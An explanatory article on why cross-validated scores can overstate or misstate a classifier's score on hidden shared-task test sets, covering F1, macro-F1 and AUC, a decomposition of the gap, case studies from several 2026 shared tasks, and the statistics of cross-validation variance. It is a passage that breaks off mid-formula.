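# Why cross-validated scores can overstate a classifier's performance on a hidden shared-task test set

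## What do cross-validation and a hidden test set each measure?

A shared task is a public machine learning competition. Teams build systems for the same problem from the same released data, and the organisers score every system on a hidden test set, whose labels they withhold until the competition ends. The format is common in natural language processing, where workshop series such as SemEval and GermEval run new tasks every year.

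Before submitting to a shared task, a team usually estimates its system's performance by cross-validation (CV). It trains the system on part of the labelled data, scores it on the rest, and repeats this with different parts held out. The official score on the hidden test set, which the team learns after submitting, is often lower, sometimes by half. The CV-to-test gap is the CV score minus the official score. Mistakes may cause some of that gap, but a careful team can have one too, because the two procedures do not measure quite the same thing.

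### How a shared task runs

*ML scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reduces the shared-task format to three parts: public training data with a label for every item, competitors who try to infer a prediction rule from it, and a referee who runs their rules on hidden test data and reports the scores.

*SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a large recent example, a task on detecting political and social polarisation in online texts in 22 languages. The dataset had 73,681 training items, 3,687 development items and 33,288 test items. In the development phase, each team could submit predictions up to 999 times and watch an open leaderboard. In the evaluation phase, the organisers closed the leaderboard, allowed five submissions and counted only the last. Across the three subtasks, participants made 9,886 submissions in the development phase and 548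 in the evaluation phase. The organisers ranked teams by average macro-F1 alone.

Other tasks follow the same plan with different rules, mostly about how much a team can learn from the hidden data.

- **Time.** *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026* (2026) gave teams three weeks for development and eight days for evaluation. In the tasks that Shaar, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks*, report, teams had a few days with the unlabelled test inputs, and the organisers had withheld the labels of the development set as well.
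- **Number of attempts.** *Overview of CHIP 2026 Shared Task 1* (2026) records a limit of five runs a day on the development set and three on the test set. For SemEval-2026 Task 5, Gehring (2026), in *Evaluation Phase Starting Now*, told participants that they had one submission a day, and also that the deciding metric had changed since the development phase.
- **Access to the test items.** The organisers of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) never released the test sets at all. Teams handed in notebooks and the organisers ran them.

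The limits exist because every returned score reveals something about the hidden labels. With unlimited scored attempts, a team could tune on the test set by trial and error, and the official score would no longer measure performance on unseen data. *StanceNakba Shared Task* (2026) bans such tuning. *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which teams saw no test scores or ranks until the official results. Some organisers publish the test labels afterwards, as those of *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) did, so a team can then see which items it got wrong.

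Teams therefore have to rely on their own estimates. The development set helps, but it can be very small. The English part of the polarisation task had 160 development items and 3,222 training items, so cross-validation on the training data gives a score based on about twenty times as many items.

### How k-fold cross-validation works

Take 1,000 labelled posts and k = 5.

1. Shuffle the posts and cut them into five folds of 200.
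2. Train a model on folds 2 to 5, which is 800 posts, and let it predict the labels of fold 1.
3. Do the same for each of the other folds, starting every time from an untrained model (or from the same pretrained one).
4. Compare the predictions with the true labels.

Five-fold cross-validation produces five models and exactly one out-of-fold prediction for each post, made by the model that was not trained on that post. The method is attractive because it lets researchers use every label for both training and scoring, without scoring any model on posts it was trained on.

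In step 4, a team can either compute the metric in each fold and average the five results, or pool the 1,000 out-of-fold predictions and compute the metric once. With folds of equal size, both methods give the same accuracy, but they can give different F1 scores because F1 is a ratio of counts whose denominator can differ between folds. The *Cross-validation* page in the manual of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, warns against treating pooled predictions as a measure of generalisation error, because they come from several distinct models. Many teams pool anyway, which is understandable when some classes are rare. In *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) worked with German tweets, and only 27 of the more than 16,000 labelled for violence glorified it. Split evenly across five folds, that is five or six per fold, too few for a meaningful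 F1 score. For the same reason, they stratified their folds, dividing the data so that each fold had about the same share of every class. An unstratified split can leave a fold with no example of a rare class.

CV usually scores different models from the one a team submits. After choosing a recipe, most teams train it once more on all 1,000 posts and submit the result, a sixth model that no fold scored. This model has seen a quarter more data than any of the fold models, so it will usually be a little better, which by itself makes the CV score slightly too low. The effect is largest when performance is still rising steeply with more data. In theory, CV estimates something closer to the average quality of the recipe than to the quality of that one final model, as Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove for ordinary linear regression in *Cross-validation*.

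Steigerwald and colleagues skipped the refit and submitted the fold models, so the CV score again measured something other than the submission. Their system takes a majority vote among nine models, the three best fold models of each of three types. All nine vote on a test tweet, but most were excluded from voting on any given training tweet because they had trained on it, so the CV score used only three votes, one per type. They call this internal score only an estimate, "a workaround for the withheld test labels".

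### The metrics, from one table

Suppose the pooled predictions for the 1,000 posts come out as follows, where "positive" means harmful.

| | Flagged as harmful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Truly harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Such a table is a confusion matrix, and all the usual scores except AUC follow from it.

Prevalence is the share of items that are truly positive, 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, 75 of 120, or 62.5%. Recall is the share of truly positive items that the classifier flags, 75 of 100, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of truly negative items that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision and the false-positive rate both depend on the 45 false alarms, but precision is calculated over the 120 flagged items and the false-positive rate over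 the 900 negative ones, so more than a third of the flags can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is only 5%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × 0.625 × 0.75 / (0.625 + 0.75) = 0.68

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. The same calculation with "harmless" as the class of interest gives precision 855/880, recall 855/900 and an F1 of 0.96. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the class scores, here (0.68 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.82. Organisers like it for unbalanced data because the 100 harmful posts count as much as the 900 harmless ones. A classifier that flags nothing has an accuracy of 90% on these posts but a macro-F1 of only 0.47.

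Two different formulas go by the name "macro-F1" (Opitz, 2024, *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*). One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes first, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The results differ by 0.002 on the table above, but they can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz reviewed 42 overview papers of SemEval classification tasks and found that macro-F1 was the most frequent metric, but fewer than a quarter of the papers gave a formula for the metric they used. At least one team in SemEval-2023 learned too late that it had been validating with one formula while the organisers scored with the other. Scorers can also differ in which classes they include. The scorer of *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026* averages over every label that occurs in the true labels or in the predictions, so a system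 that predicts a label absent from the test data adds a zero to its own average. A team should make sure that both scores come from the same scoring script before it looks for other causes of the gap.

Most classifiers output a score for each item, often a probability, and a decision threshold turns the scores into labels by counting every item above it as positive. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* compares these two steps to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. The confusion matrix above was computed at one threshold. At a lower threshold, the classifier would flag more posts, recall would rise or stay the same, and precision would usually fall.

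AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies, so computing it doesn't require choosing a single threshold. It equals the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short proof, which sets the threshold at the score of each negative item in turn. Recall is then the share of positives that score higher than that item, and averaging this share over all the negatives gives the area. With 100 harmful and 900 harmless posts, there are 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless post, and an AUC of 0.95 means that the classifier ranks 85,500 of them correctly, ignoring ties.

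AUC compares positives with negatives pair by pair, so it does not depend on how many there are of each, whereas precision does. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), the same classifier with the same threshold has a precision of 94.4% when half the cases are positive and 47.2% when 5% are. If the hidden test set has a smaller share of positives, a team's F1 can therefore drop sharply while its AUC stays about the same.

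### From one score to the other

Cross-validation assumes that the training and test items are drawn independently from one distribution, meaning the whole process that produces labelled items, including the platform, the months of collection, the search terms and the annotators. If this assumption holds, a post in a held-out fold can stand in for a test post as well as any other data could. The scikit-learn documentation describes the assumption as common in theory but rarely true in practice. Independence fails when, for example, the data contain several posts by the same author. The items do come from one distribution if the organisers shuffle a single pool of posts and cut the test set from it. The distribution can differ if they collect the test set a year later or from another website, and then no way of shuffling and splitting the released data will reproduce the difference.

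So the test data need a letter of their own, Q, which may or may not equal P. Let f be the submitted system, including its preprocessing and its threshold. Write S_P(f) for the score f would get on average on fresh data from P, and S_Q(f) for the same on fresh data from Q. Then

S_cv − S_test = [S_cv − S_P(f)] + [S_P(f) − S_Q(f)] + [S_Q(f) − S_test]

The identity above holds for any numbers because the two middle terms cancel. It is useful because each bracket has its own causes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) published a decomposition of this form in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, when they built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks. Their version starts from the score on an old, much-reused test set instead of a CV score, and it uses error rates, so the signs are reversed.

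The first bracket, S_cv − S_P(f), is the error of the CV estimate when new data come from the same distribution as the training data. It includes random error from the finite sample and a small downward bias because the fold models train on less data. It also includes two upward biases. Selection optimism arises when a team tries many systems, picks the one with the highest CV score, and reports that same score. Leakage occurs when information about the held-out items gets into training or tuning.

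The middle bracket, S_P(f) − S_Q(f), is the difference in score caused by distribution shift, since the same frozen system is scored on two kinds of data. The test posts may be about other topics, or a smaller share of them may be harmful. A threshold that suits P but not Q adds to this difference.

The last bracket, S_Q(f) − S_test, is the sampling noise of the test set, which is also finite and could by chance have been easier or harder. If a team sees the scores of several test submissions and may keep the best, this term also includes selection bias, which raises S_test and makes the gap look smaller.

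Suppose a team has a CV score of 0.82 and a test score of 0.72, and the two unknown values are S_P(f) = 0.78 and S_Q(f) = 0.70. The gap of 0.10 then consists of 0.04 from the CV estimate, 0.08 from shift and −0.02 from a lucky test sample. Because these terms can have opposite signs and cancel, a gap near zero does not prove that CV was sound.

A team can't observe S_P(f) or S_Q(f) directly, so it can't tell from one system's two scores how much each cause contributed to the gap. Recht and colleagues make the same point about their own decomposition, noting that for a single model it is unclear how to separate adaptation to the old test set from a change in the data. Comparing several systems helps. In *Overview of CHIP 2026 Shared Task 1*, a task on finding descriptions of patients' symptoms and traits in medical papers, the best score was 0.8071 on the development set and 0.7389 on the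 test set. Judging by the reported margins over the organisers' baseline, the baseline fell from about 0.725 to 0.655, also a drop of about seven points. These are development-set scores, not CV scores, and the leading team may not have been the same in both phases. But a baseline is rarely tuned for weeks against a leaderboard, so selection is a poor explanation for similar drops in both systems, and a harder test set is a better one.

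## How large are the gaps in real shared tasks?

Nobody has systematically collected the gaps between cross-validated and test scores. Organisers have the official scores but seldom ask teams what scores they expected, so most known pairs of scores come from papers in which a team chose to report both. Many teams also drop out before the end. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict how cells respond when researchers suppress a gene, in which the validation leaderboard listed 1,458 teams and the final one listed 807. A team whose score collapsed may never write a paper, but a surprising collapse also gives it something to report, so the direction of the bias is unclear. We can use the published pairs to see how large gaps get in practice, but not to estimate how common gaps of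 that size are.

Organisers' overview papers are less selective, but the pre-test score they report usually comes from the development leaderboard. Teams can tune against that leaderboard for weeks, so the drop from development to test score is related to the CV-to-test gap but is not the same quantity.

### Twenty-four pairs from GermEval 2026

Steigerwald and colleagues give an unusually complete record for the GermEval 2026 task on harmful content in German tweets, with the CV score and the official test score of six submissions on four subtasks. Two subtasks are binary, detecting calls for action and detecting criminal defamation. The other two are to sort tweets into four classes by their stance towards the democratic order and into six classes by how they involve violence. All scores are macro-F1 in percent, written as CV → test.

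| Submission | Call to action | Democratic order | Violence | Defamation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.93 → 89.17 | 63.56 → 66.89 | 51.56 → 53.43 | 79.25 → 78.61 |
| 2 | 86.00 → 89.08 | 68.41 → 67.15 | 57.21 → 54.84 | 81.03 → 80.93 |
| 3 | 86.08 → 88.78 | 67.23 → 68.67 | 54.58 → 51.64 | 81.25 → 81.61 |
| 4 | 87.01 → 88.39 | 72.42 → 64.37 | 61.70 → 50.38 | 81.89 → 83.02 |
| 5 | 87.12 → 88.41 | 71.66 → 71.63 | 63.71 → 51.12 | 81.64 → 80.58 |
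| 6 | 87.54 → 89.56 | 72.20 → 71.36 | 66.25 → 51.10 | 82.13 → 83.02 |
| Mean gap (CV − test) | −2.45 | +0.90 | +7.08 | −0.10 |
| Correlation (r) | −0.15 | 0.26 | −0.61 | 0.90 |

The two scores differed by 3.34 points on average, ignoring direction. The test score was lower in only 12 of the 24 pairs, and CV was too high by 1.36 points on average. For calls to action, CV was too low every time. For defamation it was nearly exact, although that subtask had the smallest test set, 577 tweets. The violence subtask accounts for more than half of the total discrepancy, and its CV score rose by almost 15 points between the first submission and the last while its test score fell by more than two.

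CV and test scores correlate at r = 0.947 across all 24 pairs, and Steigerwald and colleagues conclude that CV ranked the submissions well, except on violence. Most of that correlation comes from pooling subtasks of different difficulty. Test scores are in the low fifties for violence and near 89 for calls to action, so any estimate that was lower for hard subtasks than for easy ones would correlate strongly with them. But a team has to choose between systems for the same subtask, and CV was much less informative for that. After each subtask's average is subtracted from its scores, the correlation across the 24 pairs is −0.07.

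Six submissions are too few for a stable correlation within a subtask. For the democratic order, r is 0.26 with all six and 0.88 without submission 4. The submission with the highest CV score had the best test score for calls to action and tied for the best for defamation. For violence it ranked fifth of the six, and for the democratic order it ranked last, more than seven points below the best. The team still came first on all four subtasks, and its second submission was the one that placed first on violence.

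The large gaps occur in ensembles that include a "positive-class specialist", a model trained without the majority class, which therefore assigns every tweet to one of the rarer classes. Submissions 4 to 6 use such a specialist for the democratic order and for violence. The CV score was too high in all six of these ensembles, by a mean of 8.0 points, while the other 18 have a mean absolute gap of 1.8. The authors' explanation for violence is that the strongest submissions gained rare classes in CV and lost them again on the test. On the democratic order, two of the three specialist ensembles had almost no gap, and the authors suggest this is because their specialists used a much larger language model. But the same large model was the specialist in the last two violence submissions, which have the widest gaps in the table, so model size can't be the full explanation.

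The voting may also have contributed, because CV used three votes per tweet and the deployed system used nine. Under CV, a specialist's rare label could beat the majority class only if one of the two ordinary voters agreed with it. In the deployed system, three specialist votes and two of the six ordinary votes are enough to outvote the other four, so the share of ordinary voters needed for a rare label fell from half to a third. The authors report that submission 4 assigned too many rare labels on the democratic order, although they don't trace this to the vote count.

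The difference in votes can also lower CV scores. Submission 1 had only two model types, so a tweet got two votes in CV and six on the test. If the two disagreed, the tie-breaking rule would have favoured the majority class, lowering recall on the rare ones. This is consistent with the results, since CV underestimated submission 1 most on three of the four subtasks. More votes also tend to average out individual errors, which may be why the test scores for calls to action were higher throughout.

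### Twelve more pairs from the same team

The same team got different results in a task on sponsored segments in children's YouTube videos. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026*, list 12 pairs of cross-validated and test scores, from four submissions on three subtasks, and the test score is lower in every pair. The average gap is 0.20 for the type of commercial relationship, 0.05 for the product category and 0.02 for possible breaches of consumer law. These gaps remained even though the team had kept all segments from one channel in the same fold, to match a test set of new channels, and knew the test scores of its earlier uploads when it put together the later ones.

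Part of it is built into the CV figure, which is the average of the three best folds out of five. If fold scores follow a normal distribution, the best three of five average about 0.55 standard deviations above the mean of all five. With a standard deviation of 0.04 between folds, that alone would produce a gap of 0.02, as large as the one for consumer law. It can't produce a gap of 0.20, which would take a standard deviation of 0.36. (In the other direction, the CV figure averages the scores of the individual model types, and an ensemble usually does better than its members. For four of the 12 pairs it also includes a specialist scored only on rare classes, so those gaps are rougher still.)

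The authors say they have not established why their system did so badly on the first subtask. Macro-F1 can easily drop a lot on this subtask because it has five classes, two of which cover 93% of the labelled data, and the rarest occurs only twice in 2,857 segments. If a class occurs in the test data and the system never gets it right, the five-class average can fall by up to 0.2. The best competing entry scored about 0.85 on this subtask against the team's 0.65, so the test set was not impossibly hard.

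For one submission, the team chose its system for the first subtask by development-set score instead of cross-validation score. That system had the best development score of the four and the worst test score, 0.534. The team later split the 504 development segments into two halves, again by channel, and scored 300 candidate ensembles on both. The candidates' rankings on the two halves had correlations of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.37 for the three subtasks. On the first subtask, the best candidate on one half scored 0.267 lower on the other.

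### Scores that fell by almost half

AraGenre 2026, a shared task on classifying Arabic texts by genre, had one of the largest documented falls between development and final scores. El-Haj, Ezzini and colleagues (2026) report in *AraGenre 2026* that, for the 13 finalists whose names the organisers could match across phases, the best development scores averaged 0.934 and the final scores averaged 0.526. The metric is the mean of two macro-F1 scores, one for six broad genres and one for specific genres such as Sudanese song lyrics.

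The organisers designed the two phases to differ. The released data were mostly synthetic, with 140 training examples and 110 development examples. The development examples covered six specific genres, while the final test had 27,972 naturally occurring texts in 74 specific genres. None of the 74 had appeared with labels before, and teams received only a name and a definition for each. El-Haj and colleagues warn against reading the two scores as estimates from the same distribution, and their baseline's results support the warning. The baseline, which matches each text to the most similar genre definition, fell from 0.466 to 0.247. It lost 47% and the teams lost 44%, so overfitting to the development set is not needed to explain a fall of this size. No split of the 140 training examples could have shown how a system would handle 74 unfamiliar genres.

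Scores also fall by similar proportions where the organisers planned no such break. In COLIEE 2026, a competition on legal texts, one score dropped from 0.311 to 0.177. A better-documented example comes from SemEval-2026 Task 6, on how politicians evade questions in interviews. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Syed and Pedersen, 2026) describes an entry to the second subtask, which distinguishes nine kinds of answer, from explicit replies to claims of ignorance. The entry scored 0.45 in the development phase, ninth of 24 teams, and 0.28 in the evaluation phase, 30th of 33.

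While looking for the cause of the gap, the authors found that their training script had given every item in the validation split the same dummy label. The script used the score on that split to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep, so it had effectively kept the model from a random point in training. After they repaired the split and retrained with stratified cross-validation, the internal score was 0.51 and the official score was still 0.28, so the repair widened the gap from 0.17 to 0.23.

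Syed and Pedersen attribute the remaining gap to distribution shift, made worse by class imbalance. The first subtask, which applies three coarser labels to the same kind of question-answer pairs, complicates that explanation. The team's score there rose from 0.66 on 308 held-out items to 0.76 on the 237 evaluation items, and two other versions of the system also improved. The mix of classes did change, with clear replies making up 26% of the held-out items and 36% of the evaluation items. But the system also recognised a larger share of both the clear and the ambivalent replies, so the new interviews were, if anything, easier for it. The shift may have hurt the nine-way task and helped the three-way task, or results on the rare classes may simply be unstable. The smallest of those classes would have about five items in the evaluation set if it were as frequent as in training.

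### Small gaps, and tests that turned out easier

Gaps can differ almost as much between the metrics of one task as between tasks. In the CHIP 2026 task on medical papers, the best overall score fell by about seven points from development to test, and so did the baseline's. *Overview of CHIP 2026 Shared Task 1* breaks that score down into four parts. The F1 for finding and identifying individual mentions of symptoms and traits barely moved, from 0.789 to 0.772, but the F1 for linking them to the right patient, averaged over patients, fell from 0.808 to 0.650. The baseline, which the organisers had not tuned on the task's data, followed the same pattern, falling from 0.738 to 0.721 on the first metric and from 0.688 to 0.519 on the second. The development set contained only 53 patients from 20 articles, compared with 244 from 100 in the test set, so its patients may have been easier.

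A rule-based entry in the FinReason Cup 2026, a competition on financial data, fell from 96.32% accuracy in development to 95.29% on the test, a difference of only seven cases out of 680. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) suggests that the drop may come from two design choices that were kept because they had improved the development score. Chance could also explain it, and the author could not confirm that the submission ranked on the test was the one scored in development.

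Gaps vary in older tasks too. In the 2019 task on detecting propaganda in news sentences, 20 teams appear on both the development and the test leaderboard, and 19 of them had a lower F1 on the test set, typically by about 0.07. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov (2019), in *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection*, took the decline as a possible sign of overfitting to the development set. Overfitting was probably only part of the cause, because their baseline, which used only sentence length and default settings, also fell, from 0.473 to 0.435. One team's drop from 0.655 to 0.183 looks more like a technical failure. In the other half of the task, which was to find the exact propagandist fragment, scores were low but stable, and the winner's went from 0.242 to 0.249.

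Cross-validation (CV) came close to the test score for a simple system in SemEval-2022 Task 4, on condescending language about vulnerable groups. *SATLab at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (Bestgen, 2022) describes a logistic regression on counts of short character and word sequences, with two parameters tuned by five-fold CV. The CV score was 0.03 above the test F1 of 0.427 on the first subtask and 0.008 above the test score of 0.256 on the second. The reported CV scores were the same ones used for tuning, which can bias them upward, but tuning two parameters of a simple model leaves little room for that bias. An accurate CV estimate doesn't imply a strong system, since this one finished in the middle of the field at best.

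Teams sometimes score higher on the test set than on their own validation data. Kalyan, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Handshakes AI Research at CASE 2021 Task 1*, held out a fixed part of the training data instead of cross-validating. Their F1 for recognising sentences about protests and similar events rose from 0.667 in validation to 0.851 on the test in Portuguese, and from 0.695 to 0.833 in Spanish. In English, which had far more training data, it hardly changed. On the subtask of extracting the details of an event, the English score fell from 82.5 to 73.5. They had no firm explanation for the gains, but suggested that their small validation sets had happened to contain harder examples, or that the organisers had deliberately composed the test set differently.

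### Gap size and ranking

A large gap does little harm if it affects all candidates equally, because the team still submits the best one. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long engineering tasks, is not a shared task but comes close to this case. The average development score exceeded the hidden score by 10 to 22 points for 13 of its 14 models and by 35 for the other, yet the two rankings correlated at 0.96. As with the pooled GermEval figure, a high correlation is easier to reach when the things compared differ widely, and these 14 models probably differ more from one another than one team's variants would.

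In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) built 96 variants of a classifier that detects depression from interviews, using six learning methods and different combinations of text, audio and video. They scored every variant by five-fold CV on 219 participants and then on the official 56-participant test set of a widely used dataset, so there was no selective reporting. The variant with the best CV score, which a team selecting by CV would have submitted, came 20th on the test. The test winner had ranked 41st in CV, and no variant was in the top three on both.

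## How far can the two scores differ by chance?

The depression test had only 56 participants, so chance alone could reorder many of the 96 variants. CV and test scores both come from limited samples, so they would differ somewhat even without mistakes or distribution shift. A team needs to know how large a gap chance could produce before it looks for another explanation.

### What cross-validation estimates

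Cross-validation slightly underestimates the final model's performance on average, because the fold models train on less data than the final one. This assumes that the team has not used the score for tuning and that nothing leaks between the folds. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) call cross-validation "conservative for the deployed model" in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*.

This bias is usually small. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, Bates and colleagues put it on the order of 1/n, where n is the number of labelled items. The random error of the CV score shrinks only with 1/√n, so it is much larger than the bias in any sizeable dataset. The bias matters more for models that keep improving as the data grow. In *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) saw this with decision trees and random forests.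 They trained on two thirds of the data and built an interval from the remaining third. As the dataset grew, the interval missed the true error more often, because it narrowed around a value that was still too pessimistic.

A CV estimate can also carry very little information about the particular model that a team submits. Suppose a team fits a linear regression by ordinary least squares. The fitted model's true error, meaning its average squared error on fresh data, depends partly on luck, since another sample of the same size would have given slightly different coefficients. Bates and colleagues prove that if the noise in the labels is normally distributed with constant variance, then for a given set of feature values the CV estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. So among samples with those feature values, the CV estimate is no higher on average when the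 team has drawn an unlucky sample and fitted a bad model.

The proof is short.

1. The true error depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients.
2. The CV estimate depends only on the residuals, the part of the labels that the full regression leaves unexplained. To see why, add the same linear function of the features to every label. Each fold model absorbs the addition, its predictions shift by exactly as much as the labels, and no held-out error changes.
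3. In this model the coefficients and the residuals are independent, which is a classical result about linear regression.

So if two teams had the same feature values but independent noise in their labels, each could estimate its own model's error just as accurately from the other's CV estimate. CV instead tracks the average error of models fitted to other samples of the same kind.

The theorem covers only least squares, and the distinction between a model's own error and the average error matters less when there are many more observations than features. The distinction made little difference in the experiments of Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, whose intervals contained the trained model's error about as often as the average error. But a submitted model can be somewhat better or worse than its training procedure usually produces, and a team shouldn't count on CV to reveal which. Random seeds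 add to this variation. Steigerwald and colleagues trained each of their GermEval fold models only once, so the effect of the seed on their scores is unknown.

### Why the usual error bars are too narrow

The usual way to put an error bar on a CV score is to divide the standard deviation of the individual out-of-fold errors by √n. In the confusion matrix used earlier to define the metrics, the classifier labelled 930 of 1,000 posts correctly. The standard error of that accuracy is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000) = 0.008, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.016.

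This calculation treats the 1,000 errors as independent, and they are not. Two posts in the same fold get their predictions from the same model, so a bad model hurts both. Two posts in different folds get theirs from models that share most of their training data, and each post helped to train the model that scored the other. For K folds, Bates and colleagues write the variance of the average error as

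Var = (1/n) · a₁ + ((n/K − 1)/n) · a₂ + ((n − n/K)/n) · a₃

where a₁ is the variance of a single error, a₂ the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance of two errors in different folds. With 1,000 posts and five folds, the three weights are 0.001, 0.199 and 0.8. The covariances are tiny, but their weights are so much larger that a correlation of just 0.001 between errors would double the variance. The usual formula keeps only the first term.

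Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimate of the variance from a single CV run is unbiased for every distribution, so estimating a₂ and a₃ from the same run does not solve the problem. From one run, a team can average the squared errors, the products of errors within folds, and the products across folds. The expected value of each average is one of the three a's plus the square of the true mean error, which is also unknown. This gives three equations with four unknowns, and no combination of them isolates the variance.

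Bates and colleagues simulated data with 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the label. They fitted a penalised logistic regression and built ordinary 90% intervals from ten-fold CV. These intervals missed the true error 31% of the time, rather than the intended 10%. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

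They address this by measuring the error of CV directly. They set one fold aside, run CV on the rest, and compare the result with the average error on the fold they set aside. They repeat this many times and use the squared differences, after subtracting the noise of the held-out fold, to estimate how far off CV tends to be. They call this nested cross-validation, but that name more often refers to a different procedure, in which all tuning is repeated inside each training part.

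A dataset with eleven times as many features as observations is an extreme case. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 kinds of interval on 19 sources of data, mostly simulated, with up to 10,000 observations. The usual CV interval, at a nominal 95%, was too narrow there as well, but in most settings its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, fell short by less than ten points on average. (They analysed three especially erratic sources separately.)

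*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports much worse coverage on 1,833 benchmark datasets. Nominal 95% intervals built from k-fold standard errors covered the true value only about 55% of the time, or about 70% after a correction for the small number of folds. The paper estimates that the intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. Intervals that narrow would still cover the true value about 75% of the time if they were centred correctly, so their width can't be the whole explanation. According to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), intervals undercover when they are too narrow or off centre. Both problems may have contributed here.

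Better intervals exist, at the price of more training runs. For datasets of more than about 100 items, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend a method called the corrected resampled t. A team makes at least 25 random splits, each with 90% of the data for training, and computes the variance s² of the 25 scores. The naive squared standard error of their average would be s²/25. The corrected one is

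SE² = (1/25 + 10/90) · s²

which makes the standard error almost twice as large. The additional term allows for the overlap between the splits. It is a heuristic, and O'Connell and Speiser show that it can err in either direction. The benchmark did not include F1 or AUC, although the method needs only one score per split and could in theory handle both.

Repeating CV with new shuffles is cheaper to describe than to interpret. O'Connell and Speiser prove that, for metrics that average over items, the variance after R repetitions is

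sampling variance + (split noise of one run) / R

Split noise comes from the random assignment of items to folds. Sampling variance comes from having these 1,000 posts rather than another 1,000, and repeating CV doesn't reduce it. If a team repeats CV 20 times and reports the standard deviation of the 20 results as its error bar, it has measured only the split noise.

Their theory also shows that in large samples, under fairly mild conditions, the main part of the variance does not depend on the number of folds. This contradicts a common belief that more folds make CV noisier because the training sets overlap more. But the number of folds can matter in the worst case. In *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) consider learning methods that minimise the training error. A fresh validation set of n items gives an estimate with mean squared error of order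 1/n. For k-fold CV, they prove that the worst-case error is at least of order √k/n, and for some methods it is of order k/n, no better than scoring a single fold.

One of Nachum and colleagues' test cases is a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the more common training label. Suppose the data are 50 harmful and 50 harmless posts, and one post is held out at a time. Holding out a harmful post leaves a harmless majority, so the classifier predicts "harmless" and is wrong. Holding out a harmless post causes the opposite error. CV therefore reports an error of 100%, although either constant prediction would be wrong only half the time on a balanced population. This result is compatible with O'Connell and Speiser's theory, which assumes that small groups of items have little joint effect on the model, because here a single post determines every prediction. Nachum and colleagues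 find that fewer folds are better for this classifier but more folds are better for a learner of linear functions, so no single number of folds is best for every learner.

### How much fold scores vary

In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of noise on a real task, detecting facial action units in video. Action units are small muscle movements such as raising the inner brows or pressing the lips together. They split the people in one widely used dataset into three folds, repeated this with four random partitions, and kept everything else the same, including a decision threshold of 0.5.

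F1 varied at least about twice as much as AUC for nine of the 12 action units, while AUC varied slightly more for two others. Rare labels were the least stable. Pressing the lips together occurs in about 4% of the frames, and its F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.32 depending on which people were in the fold. Raising the upper lip occurs in about 65% of the frames, and its F1 stayed between 0.89 and 0.92. Averaged over all 12 units, the 95% margin was ±0.065 for F1 and ±0.034 for AUC.

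Hinduja and colleagues use the ±0.065 margin to judge whether published results differ by more than noise. They list 17 methods with average F1 scores between 0.627 and 0.668 and conclude that the differences within this range are mostly indistinguishable from noise. But their margin describes the score on a single fold, while the published scores are averages over folds. The margin rose to ±0.099 with five folds because each fold contained fewer people, but this doesn't mean that a five-fold average is that much noisier than a three-fold one.

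If the fold scores were independent, averaging three of them would reduce the margin to about ±0.038. The published scores also average over the 12 action units, whereas the ±0.065 is the average of the units' separate margins. If the units varied independently, the margin of the overall score would be only about ±0.013. If they rose and fell together, it would stay near ±0.038. Gains of 0.005, which are common in this literature, are still too small to distinguish from noise, but the 0.041 difference between the best and worst of the 17 methods may be real. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) states in its subtitle that cross-validation reduces the variance of benchmark scores "surprisingly well".

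The single-fold margin is more relevant to the hidden test score than to the cross-validated score, because the hidden test set is one sample that the organisers score once. If it is about as large as a fold, its score will vary about as much as a fold score does.

### How noisy is the test score?

In the training data for the GermEval defamation subtask, 12.7% of the tweets were defamatory. If the share was the same in the test set, about 73 of its 577 tweets were defamatory. Recall is calculated from only those 73 tweets, so for a recall of 0.80, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 73) = 0.047, and the 95% margin is about ±0.09.

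F1 has no equally simple formula, but a standard approximation gives a usable one. If precision and recall both equal F, and n test items are truly positive, then

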